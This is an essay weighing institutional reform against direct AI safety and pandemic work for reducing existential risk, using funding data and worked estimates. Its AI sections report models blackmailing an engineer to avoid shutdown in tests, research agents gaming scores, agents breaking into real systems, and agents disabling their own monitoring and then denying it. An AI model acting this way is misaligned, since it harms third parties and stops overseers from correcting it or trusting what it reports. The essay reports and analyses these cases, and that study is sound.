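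This objection is strong against any detailed plan for the year 3000, but much weaker against reforms whose main benefit would come soon. Safeguards against a coup in the next 20 years could help the distant future by preventing a permanent dictatorship, even if we can't predict what free people would do in later centuries. It can also be unclear which direction to push when reducing existential risk. People disagree, for example, about whether slowing AI down would make it safer. And "not creating the dangers" depends partly on institutions, because somebody has to persuade rival governments and companies to hold back together.

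MacAskill replies that unexplored fields often prove tractable once people work on them. Few people have seriously studied which reforms would improve the very long run, so the shortage of good ideas is only weak evidence that none exist. But we tend to remember the fields that made progress. Seismologists have studied earthquakes for more than a century and still can't predict when a large one will strike. They can at least see when a prediction fails, whereas nobody alive today will see whether a reform improved the world a thousand years from now.

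MacAskill's argument supports a modest research programme. If spending $10 million on research has a 10 per cent chance of identifying a reform worth $1 billion, the expected benefit is ten times the cost. The argument gives much weaker support for spending $1 billion on a particular reform before anyone has done the research.

### What should a reformer do first?

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, recommends work on institutional decision-making as possibly among the best ways to improve the long-term future. It is less confident about this than about some other areas, largely because it doesn't know which kind of work is most valuable. The experts it has consulted disagree a lot. Partly for that reason, it is somewhat sceptical that the problem is as pressing as better-defined ones such as AI safety and nuclear risk.

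One of its doubts is about forecasting and prediction markets. Companies could make money from better predictions, so more of them might already use these methods if they were very useful. American gambling law has held prediction markets back, which weakens this argument. The argument doesn't apply to the political representation of future generations, because no company can sell services to people who don't yet exist.

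Another doubt is that someone who cares most about one problem can usually do more by working on it directly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans waited much longer for reliable rapid tests than people in comparable countries did. A reformer could try to improve how the whole US government makes decisions, or could find out what delayed the tests and fix that before the next pandemic. The narrower job is easier to define, and people could tell sooner whether it had worked. General reform makes more sense when the same weakness worsens many problems, or when nobody can fix the particular problem without it.

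80,000 Hours thinks overcoming bureaucratic resistance may matter even more than inventing better techniques. New methods take effort right away and threaten some people's influence, while their benefits are often distant and hard to demonstrate. It therefore suggests that would-be reformers take jobs in important institutions to learn how they work, even if they can't change anything at first.

The Effective Institutions Project has tried to work out which institutions those should be. Its researchers profiled 41 organisations and concluded that ten of them, including the US president's office and several technology companies, accounted for over 70 per cent of the opportunity to reduce existential risk. They put total existential risk over the next century at about 8 per cent and estimated that spending $100 million a year on well-designed efforts could remove up to a tenth of it. At the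 upper estimate, that would be $10 billion over the century for a reduction of 0.8 percentage points, or $1.25 billion for each tenth of a point. Shulman and Thornley expected their package to cost up to $400 billion for a reduction of at least a tenth of a point, about 320 times as much.

That comparison uses one group's most optimistic figure and another's deliberately cautious one, so the true gap is probably much smaller. The project's researchers spent at most about 300 hours on the whole exercise, based most of their profiles on desk research alone, and asked readers not to take the numbers literally. Their estimate also assumes that donors can find well-designed strategies for changing these institutions, but the experts 80,000 Hours consulted don't agree on what those strategies are.

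## Can existential risk from AI be reduced by working on it directly?

People who work directly on AI risk can test their ideas much faster than people who reform governments. A researcher can train a small model in half an hour and measure whether it gives deceptive answers less often. It is far harder to find out whether the same training makes a catastrophe less likely, because the catastrophe people fear would come from systems more capable than any we can test today.

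There are four main kinds of direct work. Developers use alignment training to try to give a model the goals and habits they intend. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, which is hard to know because developers create its behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers improve, rather than writing it line by line. Testers put models in staged situations to see whether they will deceive people or break rules. Lawmakers can write rules specifically for AI, such as a duty to let outsiders examine a model before its release.

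Suppose, for illustration, that an AI takeover happens only if four things go wrong in turn:

| What goes wrong | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds an AI capable of taking control | 80% | Rules that limit or delay development |
| The AI is misaligned | 30% | Alignment training |
| Nobody finds out before it acts | 60% | Interpretability and testing |
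| Nobody stops it once it acts | 70% | Monitoring, computer security, the power to shut it down |

Multiplying the four chances gives a risk of about 10 per cent. Halving any one of them halves the risk, and halving all four cuts it to about 0.6 per cent. But some measures lower one chance and raise another.

### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Ord also puts the risk from AI over the next hundred years at 10 per cent, but other estimates vary widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median probability respondents gave for human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more.

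*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a 2022 tournament in which AI experts debated the risk from AI with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. After months of discussion, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Greg Colbourn's estimate is far higher, at 90 per cent without a moratorium.

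These figures refer to slightly different events, but the disagreement is real and affects the value of direct work. A programme that halved the risk would reduce it by 5 percentage points on Ord's estimate and by 0.19 percentage points on the superforecasters'.

Both groups in the tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the AI experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. This is a good reason to distrust their forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, but it is weaker evidence about how dangerous such AI would be.

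Many of the people who worry most about AI risk are fairly relaxed about current models. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models were "pretty well aligned", but that he remained very worried about future ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July 2026 was low.

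### Training that carries over to new situations

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in tests with fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried different ways to train this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

Researchers trained an AI on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test. This cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers then tried examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice. These worked as well as the largest set of examples of resisting temptation, with about a twenty-eighth as much text,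 even though giving advice in a chat is very unlike being tempted to sabotage a rival.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit persisted through later training.

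Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect. In the example above, there is an 18 per cent chance that a sufficiently capable AI is misaligned and nobody finds out in time (0.3 × 0.6). If such training lowered the chance of misalignment to 25 per cent but raised the chance of missing it to 90 per cent, the combined chance would rise to 22.5 per cent.

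Training a model on examples of good behaviour may also leave its values unsettled. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models read different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. Such documents give developers another way to shape a model, but models that show the same good behaviour in training can behave differently elsewhere.

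A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, had no failures on the blackmail and sabotage tests. Even zero failures in 1,000 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million situations. Kutasov and colleagues say their audits can't rule out that the model would choose to take catastrophic action in some situation. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

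The strongest reason for doubt also comes from inside Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training barely generalised. They found some methods that worked better but could only partly explain why, so nobody can yet be confident that the same methods will work on a much more capable model.

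### AI agents as alignment researchers

Much alignment research is trial and error, which AI agents can do cheaply. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, agents spent 800 hours and about $18,000 on one training problem. They closed 97 per cent of the measured performance gap with a model trained on correct answers.

A broader study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen, Kirchner and their colleagues had teams of five Claude agents work on ten problems, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and shared the result with the others. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

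The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closed. A method that raised a model's score from 60 to 70 per cent closed a quarter of the gap. They combined several tests with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. Closing 40, 40 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests gives a combined score of 25 per cent, and a method that makes no progress on one of them scores zero overall.

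The agents reduced all ten problems, and the gains carried over to a test they had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. After an average of 6.4 hours, they also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which people had proposed any. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was unequal. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

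One small experiment more closely resembles what developers may need to do with more powerful systems. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent in about 60 hours, with only 2,400 examples. The released model scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. If weaker models can reliably align stronger ones, alignment research might keep pace with AI's abilities.

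But the agents could improve only what the researchers could measure. Some dangerous behaviour may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test for it. Other failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so experiments on them would take much longer. The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by luck. The researchers reported no methods from these attempts, but a more determined agent might have hidden its cheating better.

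*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. To judge whether its next model is safe, a company would have to combine many research results that people can't easily check. If that judgement rests on 50 results, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of containing a serious error that reviewers miss, the chance of at least one such error is 64 per cent.

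### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could help because it examines a model's internal workings, not only what the model says or does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Someone who could read a model's goals directly could check whether it behaves well only during tests.

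Two leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) explains how this more practical work should reduce risk. Researchers build simple tools, such as a "probe" that learns to recognise patterns inside a model associated with a hidden goal, and developers use them to monitor the model. Such a tool must be very accurate if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of dishonest actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. If one action in 10,000 is dishonest, the probe would give 99 correct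 warnings and 9,999 false ones for every million actions.

Developers may soon need these tools much more. They can now often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. In the four-step example, these changes would raise the chance that nobody finds out in time, even if the model were no worse after alignment training.

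### When agents broke into real systems

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into other people's computer systems. Anthropic investigated four cases in which Claude models gained access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

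In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI later described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

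None of this came close to an existential catastrophe, and the companies can learn from each case. But the incidents support Lindsey's worry about narrow training. A model that has learned not to attack real computers may still attack them when it thinks they are fake, so a good result in a realistic test may not carry over to a situation the model misreads. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring are more worrying in another way, because monitoring is supposed to work even when alignment training has failed.

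### Inspectors and licences

Companies have an incentive to describe their own failures favorably. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had told Congress its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The company later withdrew that statement. Outside evaluators could correct such accounts if they had enough access.

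Outside evaluators now have more access than before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It said evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes not owning shares in the company they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in November, announcing agreements with four outside organisations, including METR.

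METR's first results show what such access can achieve. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report, where it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It also thought the July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

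Readers have to take much of this on trust, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable safety concern but also serves its commercial interests. An evaluator who finds a danger also needs somebody else to act on it. If METR had a 50 per cent chance of spotting a dangerous model and a warning had a 50 per cent chance of stopping its use, evaluation would stop the use of a quarter of dangerous models.

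Governments can also restrict the release of AI models. A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

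The Welsh commissioner for future generations has never had anything like this power. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November. While the standard is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it would keep dangerous models off the market or mainly reward companies that please the government.

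Evaluators with access rights and officials who can block a release are institutions too, so a donor who rejects constitutional reform as too slow may still favour AI-specific institutional reform over general reform. Suppose the same money could make every regulator in a country 2 per cent more effective or make its AI regulator 20 per cent more effective. The narrower project does more good if the AI regulator's work accounts for more than a tenth of what is at stake. That seems likely if one accepts Ord's estimates, in which AI accounts for well over half of this century's existential risk. General reform would look better if the AI regulator's main weakness, such as secrecy, came from the way the whole government works.

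### From test scores to catastrophes

Nobody has measured how much any of this work lowers the chance of catastrophe. In tests that Kutasov and colleagues ran, misbehaviour fell from 22 to 3 per cent. If a hypothetical 10 per cent chance of catastrophe fell in the same proportion, it would drop to about 1.4 per cent. If the test results are unrelated to how a much more capable AI would behave, it would stay at 10 per cent.

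Even a weak link could matter a lot. Someone who gave the first possibility a 5 per cent chance, and otherwise expected no benefit, would still expect the risk to fall by about 0.4 percentage points. By comparison, Shulman and Thornley hoped for a reduction of at least 0.1 points from a package costing up to $400 billion. But the 5 per cent is a guess, as is the reformer's estimate of the chance that a new law will shape the distant future. The researcher gets quicker feedback than the reformer on the intermediate steps, though it could mislead if future models learn to recognise tests.

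Safety research may also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an early method for training AI on human preferences in 2017, partly with safety in mind. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which started a commercial race. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer in some ways, but it is also a better product and more useful to researchers building the next model.

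Anthropic's strategy raises the same problem. Amodei defends it as a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier raises industry standards by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He cites Anthropic's strong safeguards against biological weapons and its support for a California AI safety law when such laws were unpopular. Calvin criticizes the company's $500 billion of computing deals, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and its decision to drop unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough.

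Suppose existential risk from AI would be 20 per cent without such a company. Its safety methods, once rivals copy them, cut the risk to 15 per cent, but competition from it brings powerful AI forward by two years. If each lost year of preparation adds 2 percentage points of risk, the total is 19 per cent and the company still does some good. At 3 points, the total is 21 per cent and the world would have been safer without the company. METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as before makes the second case easier to believe. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, infers that AI may be making the company's researchers about ten times as productive. Agents like those in the alignment study could speed up safety research as well, but speeding up both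 kinds of research equally would still leave regulators less time to act.

### The case for a halt

Some people think even excellent technical work can't be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue that humanity gets only one try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first failure with an AI able to take control might leave nobody to learn from it. Researchers can practise only on weaker systems, and they don't understand the systems they train well enough to know in advance whether good behaviour will carry over to more powerful ones. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban on building more powerful systems, with monitoring of all large collections of advanced computer chips.

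Lindsey's view that training often generalises poorly fits their argument, but it is far from enough to show that the first very powerful AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Hubinger and Kutasov et al. also regard alignment as unsolved, but see that as a reason to do more research.

Every developer must succeed at alignment, which strengthens the case for a halt even for people who are more optimistic about it. Suppose ten developers each build an AI that could take over, and each AI has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so. The total risk is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. If one developer makes its own system perfectly safe, the risk falls only to 37 per cent. If that developer instead publishes a cheap method that halves each AI's chance of taking over, and all ten use it, the risk falls to 22 per cent. That is still a terrible risk, and a careless developer might not use the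 method. The calculation leaves out the possibility that an aligned AI could help contain a misaligned one.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thinks very rapid self-improvement by AI would probably kill everyone, but points out that governments could stop the companies or the companies could choose to stop. Even Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026. But no company wants to stop alone, because its rivals might overtake it.

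A ban would also get harder to enforce, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a limit on computing would have to become about 1,000 times stricter within a decade to hold capabilities where they were. Inspectors might then have to look for a few machines in an ordinary office instead of a large data centre.

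A temporary halt is also only as useful as the work people do during it. Suppose each year of alignment research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A ten-year pause would then cut a 20 per cent risk to 7 per cent. If researchers can't make much progress without studying more capable models, the pause would reduce the risk far less, and people would die waiting for medicines that advanced AI might have helped to create. People who want a halt and those who want to build carefully disagree about how much research could achieve during a pause, and results on today's models don't settle the question.

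### Why pandemic defence needs less cooperation

Preparing for pandemics is different because some of the best measures protect a country's people whatever its neighbours do. For example, a country can stockpile good masks for its essential workers or learn to make vaccines within weeks. It can also find out whether the masks work without waiting for a catastrophe.

A pandemic can cause human extinction only if no group of people survives it. Suppose ten isolated communities each have an independent 30 per cent chance of surviving the worst engineered pandemic. The chance that all of them die is 0.7^10, or 2.8 per cent. A single government or donor could pay for an eleventh such community, which would reduce that chance to 2 per cent. This removes three-tenths of the risk, whereas making one developer out of ten perfectly safe in the AI example removed less than a tenth.

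The contrast is less sharp for preventing pandemics. A single careless laboratory can release a pathogen, and if one company sells dangerous DNA without checking its customers, the checks at every other company may achieve little. One actor can also take some measures against AI risk alone, such as securing a power grid against attacks by AI agents. But these defenses would protect people only from the kinds of attack their designers had thought of, and a misaligned AI far more capable than those designers might find another.

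## Which kind of work is more neglected, and how should effort be divided?

Anyone choosing between direct work on these threats and institutional reform also needs to know how much money and labour each already gets. In AI safety, figures more than a year old are badly out of date. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders, and its entries add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects, compiled the figures from public grant lists, job adverts and private conversations. The totals include some money twice, because some funders give through others, and exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Several of the 2026 entries are only plans or estimates.

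More than half of that total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and training new people rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and are on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 on non-technical work such as governance, up from 100. The estimate covers only staff at organisations the author could find, and a reader replied that dozens were missing. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people researching alignment and control at around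 1,000.

80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year on pandemic prevention, and that spending from all sources on reducing the chance of the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion. Elsewhere, it puts spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion. The estimates probably differ because they include different amounts of ordinary public-health work.

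Support for democracy and good government is much larger and has no clear boundary. The US Congress called for at least $2.9 billion for democracy programmes abroad in its 2024 budget, although the Trump administration cancelled much of the country's foreign aid the following year. That figure excludes spending by other donor countries and the work of courts, campaigners and civil servants at home. About 5 per cent of employed American graduates work in public administration a year after leaving college.

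Few of these people are trying to help the distant future. 80,000 Hours guesses that 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the kinds of institutional decision-making reform it finds most promising, depending on who is counted. At the top of that range, about as many people do this work as do alignment research. Nearly half of the people in the AI safety count do non-technical work, much of it on laws and oversight. So by headcount, institutional work aimed at the long term may be no more neglected than technical safety research.

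### A crowded field with nearly empty parts

Greaves and Tarsney call work on values and institutions "very crowded", because huge numbers of talented people have tried to influence both for thousands of years. MacAskill and Trammell seem to reach the opposite conclusion in their paper for Forethought. They guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Survival, after adjusting money and labour for quality.

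Both claims can be true because they are based on counting different things. Suppose Survival gets about $12 billion a year, roughly the AI safety total plus the highest figure for pandemics. A field 10 to 100 times more neglected would get between $120 million and $1.2 billion. The American budget for democracy programmes alone was more than twice that upper figure, so Flourishing can't be that neglected if all such work counts in full. But if only 1 per cent of that budget went to questions that might affect the very long run, the relevant amount would be $29 million, and a gap of 10 to 100 times would be easy to believe.

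MacAskill and Trammell give the example that many people work to prevent autocracy, but very few study how to stop someone from using AI to carry out a military coup. 80,000 Hours thinks only tens of people focus directly on AI-enabled concentration of power. That may change quickly because funders are interested. In mid-2026, the effective altruism *Opportunities Board* advertised grants of $100,000 to $2 million for work on it.

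American housing policy had a similar gap. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that in the early and mid-2010s many academics blamed zoning rules for high housing costs, but hardly anyone was organising to change them. A few small grants made his foundation the biggest funder of a new movement, which has since helped to win major reforms in New York and California. Berger was listing his foundation's successes, so we can't judge from this example how often filling such gaps leads to reform.

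Greaves and Tarsney also point out that people push institutions in hundreds of competing directions. Opponents can make a field crowded even if few people share the reformers' aim. Suppose a campaign's chance of winning equals its share of the money spent by both sides. If each side spends $10 million, another $1 million raises the reformers' chance from 50 to 52.4 per cent. If their opponents spend $90 million instead, the same $1 million raises it only from 10 to 10.9 per cent. If both sides start at $10 million and the opponents match the extra $1 million, the reformers' chance stays at 50 per cent.

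Reformers may therefore do best on issues that nobody is contesting yet. MacAskill and Trammell think sensible rules for resources outside the solar system might meet little resistance, because hardly anyone pays attention to the subject. They expect more opposition to reforms that require sacrifices from people alive today, such as welfare rights for AI systems.

Many indirect ways of reducing existential risk, such as better education, are crowded because they also help people now, so governments and charities already pay for them. Greaves and Tarsney name two exceptions: long-term forecasting, which gets little attention, and health systems in poor countries, many of which are badly underfunded. More than half of the world's countries don't meet the minimum standards in the International Health Regulations, and bringing them up to standard would help them detect a pandemic early.

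### How much would people pay to avoid extinction?

Work on survival may also attract much more money in future. MacAskill and Trammell start from the value of a statistical life, around $10 million, which the US government uses to estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction is then worth 0.001 × $10 million = $10,000 to each American, or $3.3 trillion to all 330 million. MacAskill and Trammell say only that the figure is over $1 trillion, and they don't expect the country to spend that much. But they think some of this demand will become actual spending as people see the danger. Very few people have a similar wish to see distant galaxies put to their best use.

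The $10 million figure is a poor guide to what a whole country would pay. Government agencies use it for decisions such as road safety, where each person pays a little to avoid a tiny risk. Here a family of four would owe $40,000, about half a typical American household's yearly income. Removing a 20 per cent risk would be worth $2 million a person, far more than most people own. Governments also don't put the same price on every life, and may spend far more per person to free hostages than to prevent disease.

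Even people willing to pay for a safer world might not, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute, which gives each person a reason to let others pay. Voters also have to believe that the spending would reduce the risk.

Latent demand has a second effect, which favours work on survival. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that persuading people to act on a danger they already want to avoid may be easier than making them care about something new. A $1 million campaign with a 1 per cent chance of prompting $1 billion of useful public spending would be worth $10 million in expectation. Some work on Flourishing could also benefit, because most people would pay a lot to avoid living under a dictator.

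Large sums may arrive even if the public never pays, because AI has made some potential donors extremely rich. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) models a scenario, which he stresses is not a forecast, where yearly funding for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 as the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders sell shares. The field could responsibly spend only $0.92 billion in 2028, and about $20 billion would be left unspent by 2032. Manifund's total for 2026 is already more than four times the model's figure for 2027, although Chuzeville uses a stricter definition of AI safety.

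### Multiplying the three factors

MacAskill and Trammell put the scale of Flourishing at about 100 times that of Survival. If Flourishing is also 10 to 100 times more neglected, work on it would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable for a dollar to do equal good in each field. They think it is only 10 to 100 times less tractable.

The first two rows below use their numbers, and the last two are invented examples. Each figure is a comparison with Survival.

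| | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing, least favourable case | 100 | 10 | 1/100 | 10 |
| Flourishing, most favourable case | 100 | 100 | 1/10 | 1,000 |
| General democratic reform | 10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Preventing AI-enabled coups | 1 | 30 | 1/10 | 3 |

MacAskill and Trammell say that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out, which leaves the factor of 100 from scale. Yet they conclude only that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as Survival. This is much weaker than their numbers imply, and they give no calculation for this step. Perhaps they don't want to put much weight on a product of three guesses, since they call their neglectedness estimate a "rough guesstimate" and say tractability is the least certain of the three.

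They do give a reason to doubt that tractability could be a thousand times lower. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. Suppose a doubling normally solves 10 per cent. If a problem is ten times less tractable, a doubling solves 1 per cent, so solving 10 per cent takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. A problem a thousand times less tractable would take 1,000 doublings, which is impossible. They conclude that problems which seem at all tractable usually differ in tractability by a factor of no more than about 100.

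But a few ordinary doubts about a reform could cut its expected benefit by a factor of a thousand. Suppose a reform is a tenth as likely as a new safety method to be put into practice, and its effect is a tenth as likely to last. Suppose also that the effect has a 55 per cent chance of being good and a 45 per cent chance of being equally bad, which by itself cuts the expected benefit to a tenth (0.55 − 0.45). Together, the three doubts cut it to a thousandth. The gap would be smaller if safety research could also backfire, as some people fear. Even so, I think MacAskill and Trammell's cautious conclusion is easier to defend than the factor of 100.

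Institutional reform can also account for only part of that scale of 100, and the value of the next dollar varies greatly between reforms. In the table, general democratic reform has ten times the scale of preventing coups. But it already gets ten times as many resources as Survival, while preventing coups gets a thirtieth as many as Survival. The next dollar therefore does 30 times as much good if it goes to preventing coups rather than to general democratic reform.

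### Why a split can beat either extreme

These products apply only to the next dollar, because each further dollar spent in the same field usually does less good than the one before. With logarithmic returns, doubling a field's spending halves the value of the next dollar.

Greaves and Tarsney use this rule to ask how much the world should spend on reducing existential risk. They assume the world now spends 0.001 per cent of its output, or about $1 billion a year. If the next dollar spent on reducing this risk does ten times as much good as it would if given to someone in extreme poverty, the ideal amount is about 0.25 per cent of output. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the ideal is about 71 per cent, leaving roughly $3,570 a year for each person to live on. Longtermists hold views across this whole range.

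The same rule can divide money between two longtermist fields. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on survival and $20 million on improving institutions for the long term. Doubling the first amount would do 10 units of good, and doubling the second would do 1 unit. A foundation with an extra $500 million has these options:

| Extra for survival | Extra for institutions | Good done |
|---|---|---|
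| $500 million | $0 | 5.8 |
| $0 | $500 million | 4.7 |
| $382 million | $118 million | 7.5 |

The split does best because the first $118 million makes the small field almost seven times as large. Giving it the other $382 million too would add fewer than two more doublings. Most of the money still goes to survival, where a doubling does ten times as much good.

Logarithmic returns are an approximation that may not hold in a very small field. If no competent organisation exists, the first million dollars may achieve nothing. Berger writes that many of his foundation's best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or practically set up the organisation themselves. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, and MATS now trains around 100 people at a time.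 It reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety.

### Small donors, foundations and careers

Before the foundation acts, a donor with $10,000 should give all of it to institutional work rather than copy the foundation's split. The next dollar does five times as much good there, because 1/20 is five times 10/1,000, and her gift is too small to change that. After the foundation has made its grants, the next dollar does equal good in both fields, so she can choose either. If doubling the institutional field did only 0.1 units of good instead of 1, she should give everything to survival work, at least until the foundation acted.

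Small donors therefore need to know what the largest funders are doing. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) reports that Coefficient halved its funding threshold this year, from 2,000 to 1,000 times its benchmark. GiveWell, which finds cost-effective health charities, lowered its own threshold too. As large funders pay for more of the best projects, the projects left for other donors tend to be weaker.

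One way round this is to fund work that large foundations avoid. MacAskill and Trammell think private money is particularly useful for Flourishing because Coefficient would not want to fund many of its subfields. But small donors may struggle to judge such unfamiliar projects, so they could reasonably give through a specialist fund.

A large foundation's own giving changes how much good the next dollar does, so it has to spread its money across areas. Berger says Coefficient Giving has tried to make the last dollar do roughly the same good in every area. He now wants its staff to spend less time comparing areas and more time creating organisations that could use much larger sums. Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time.

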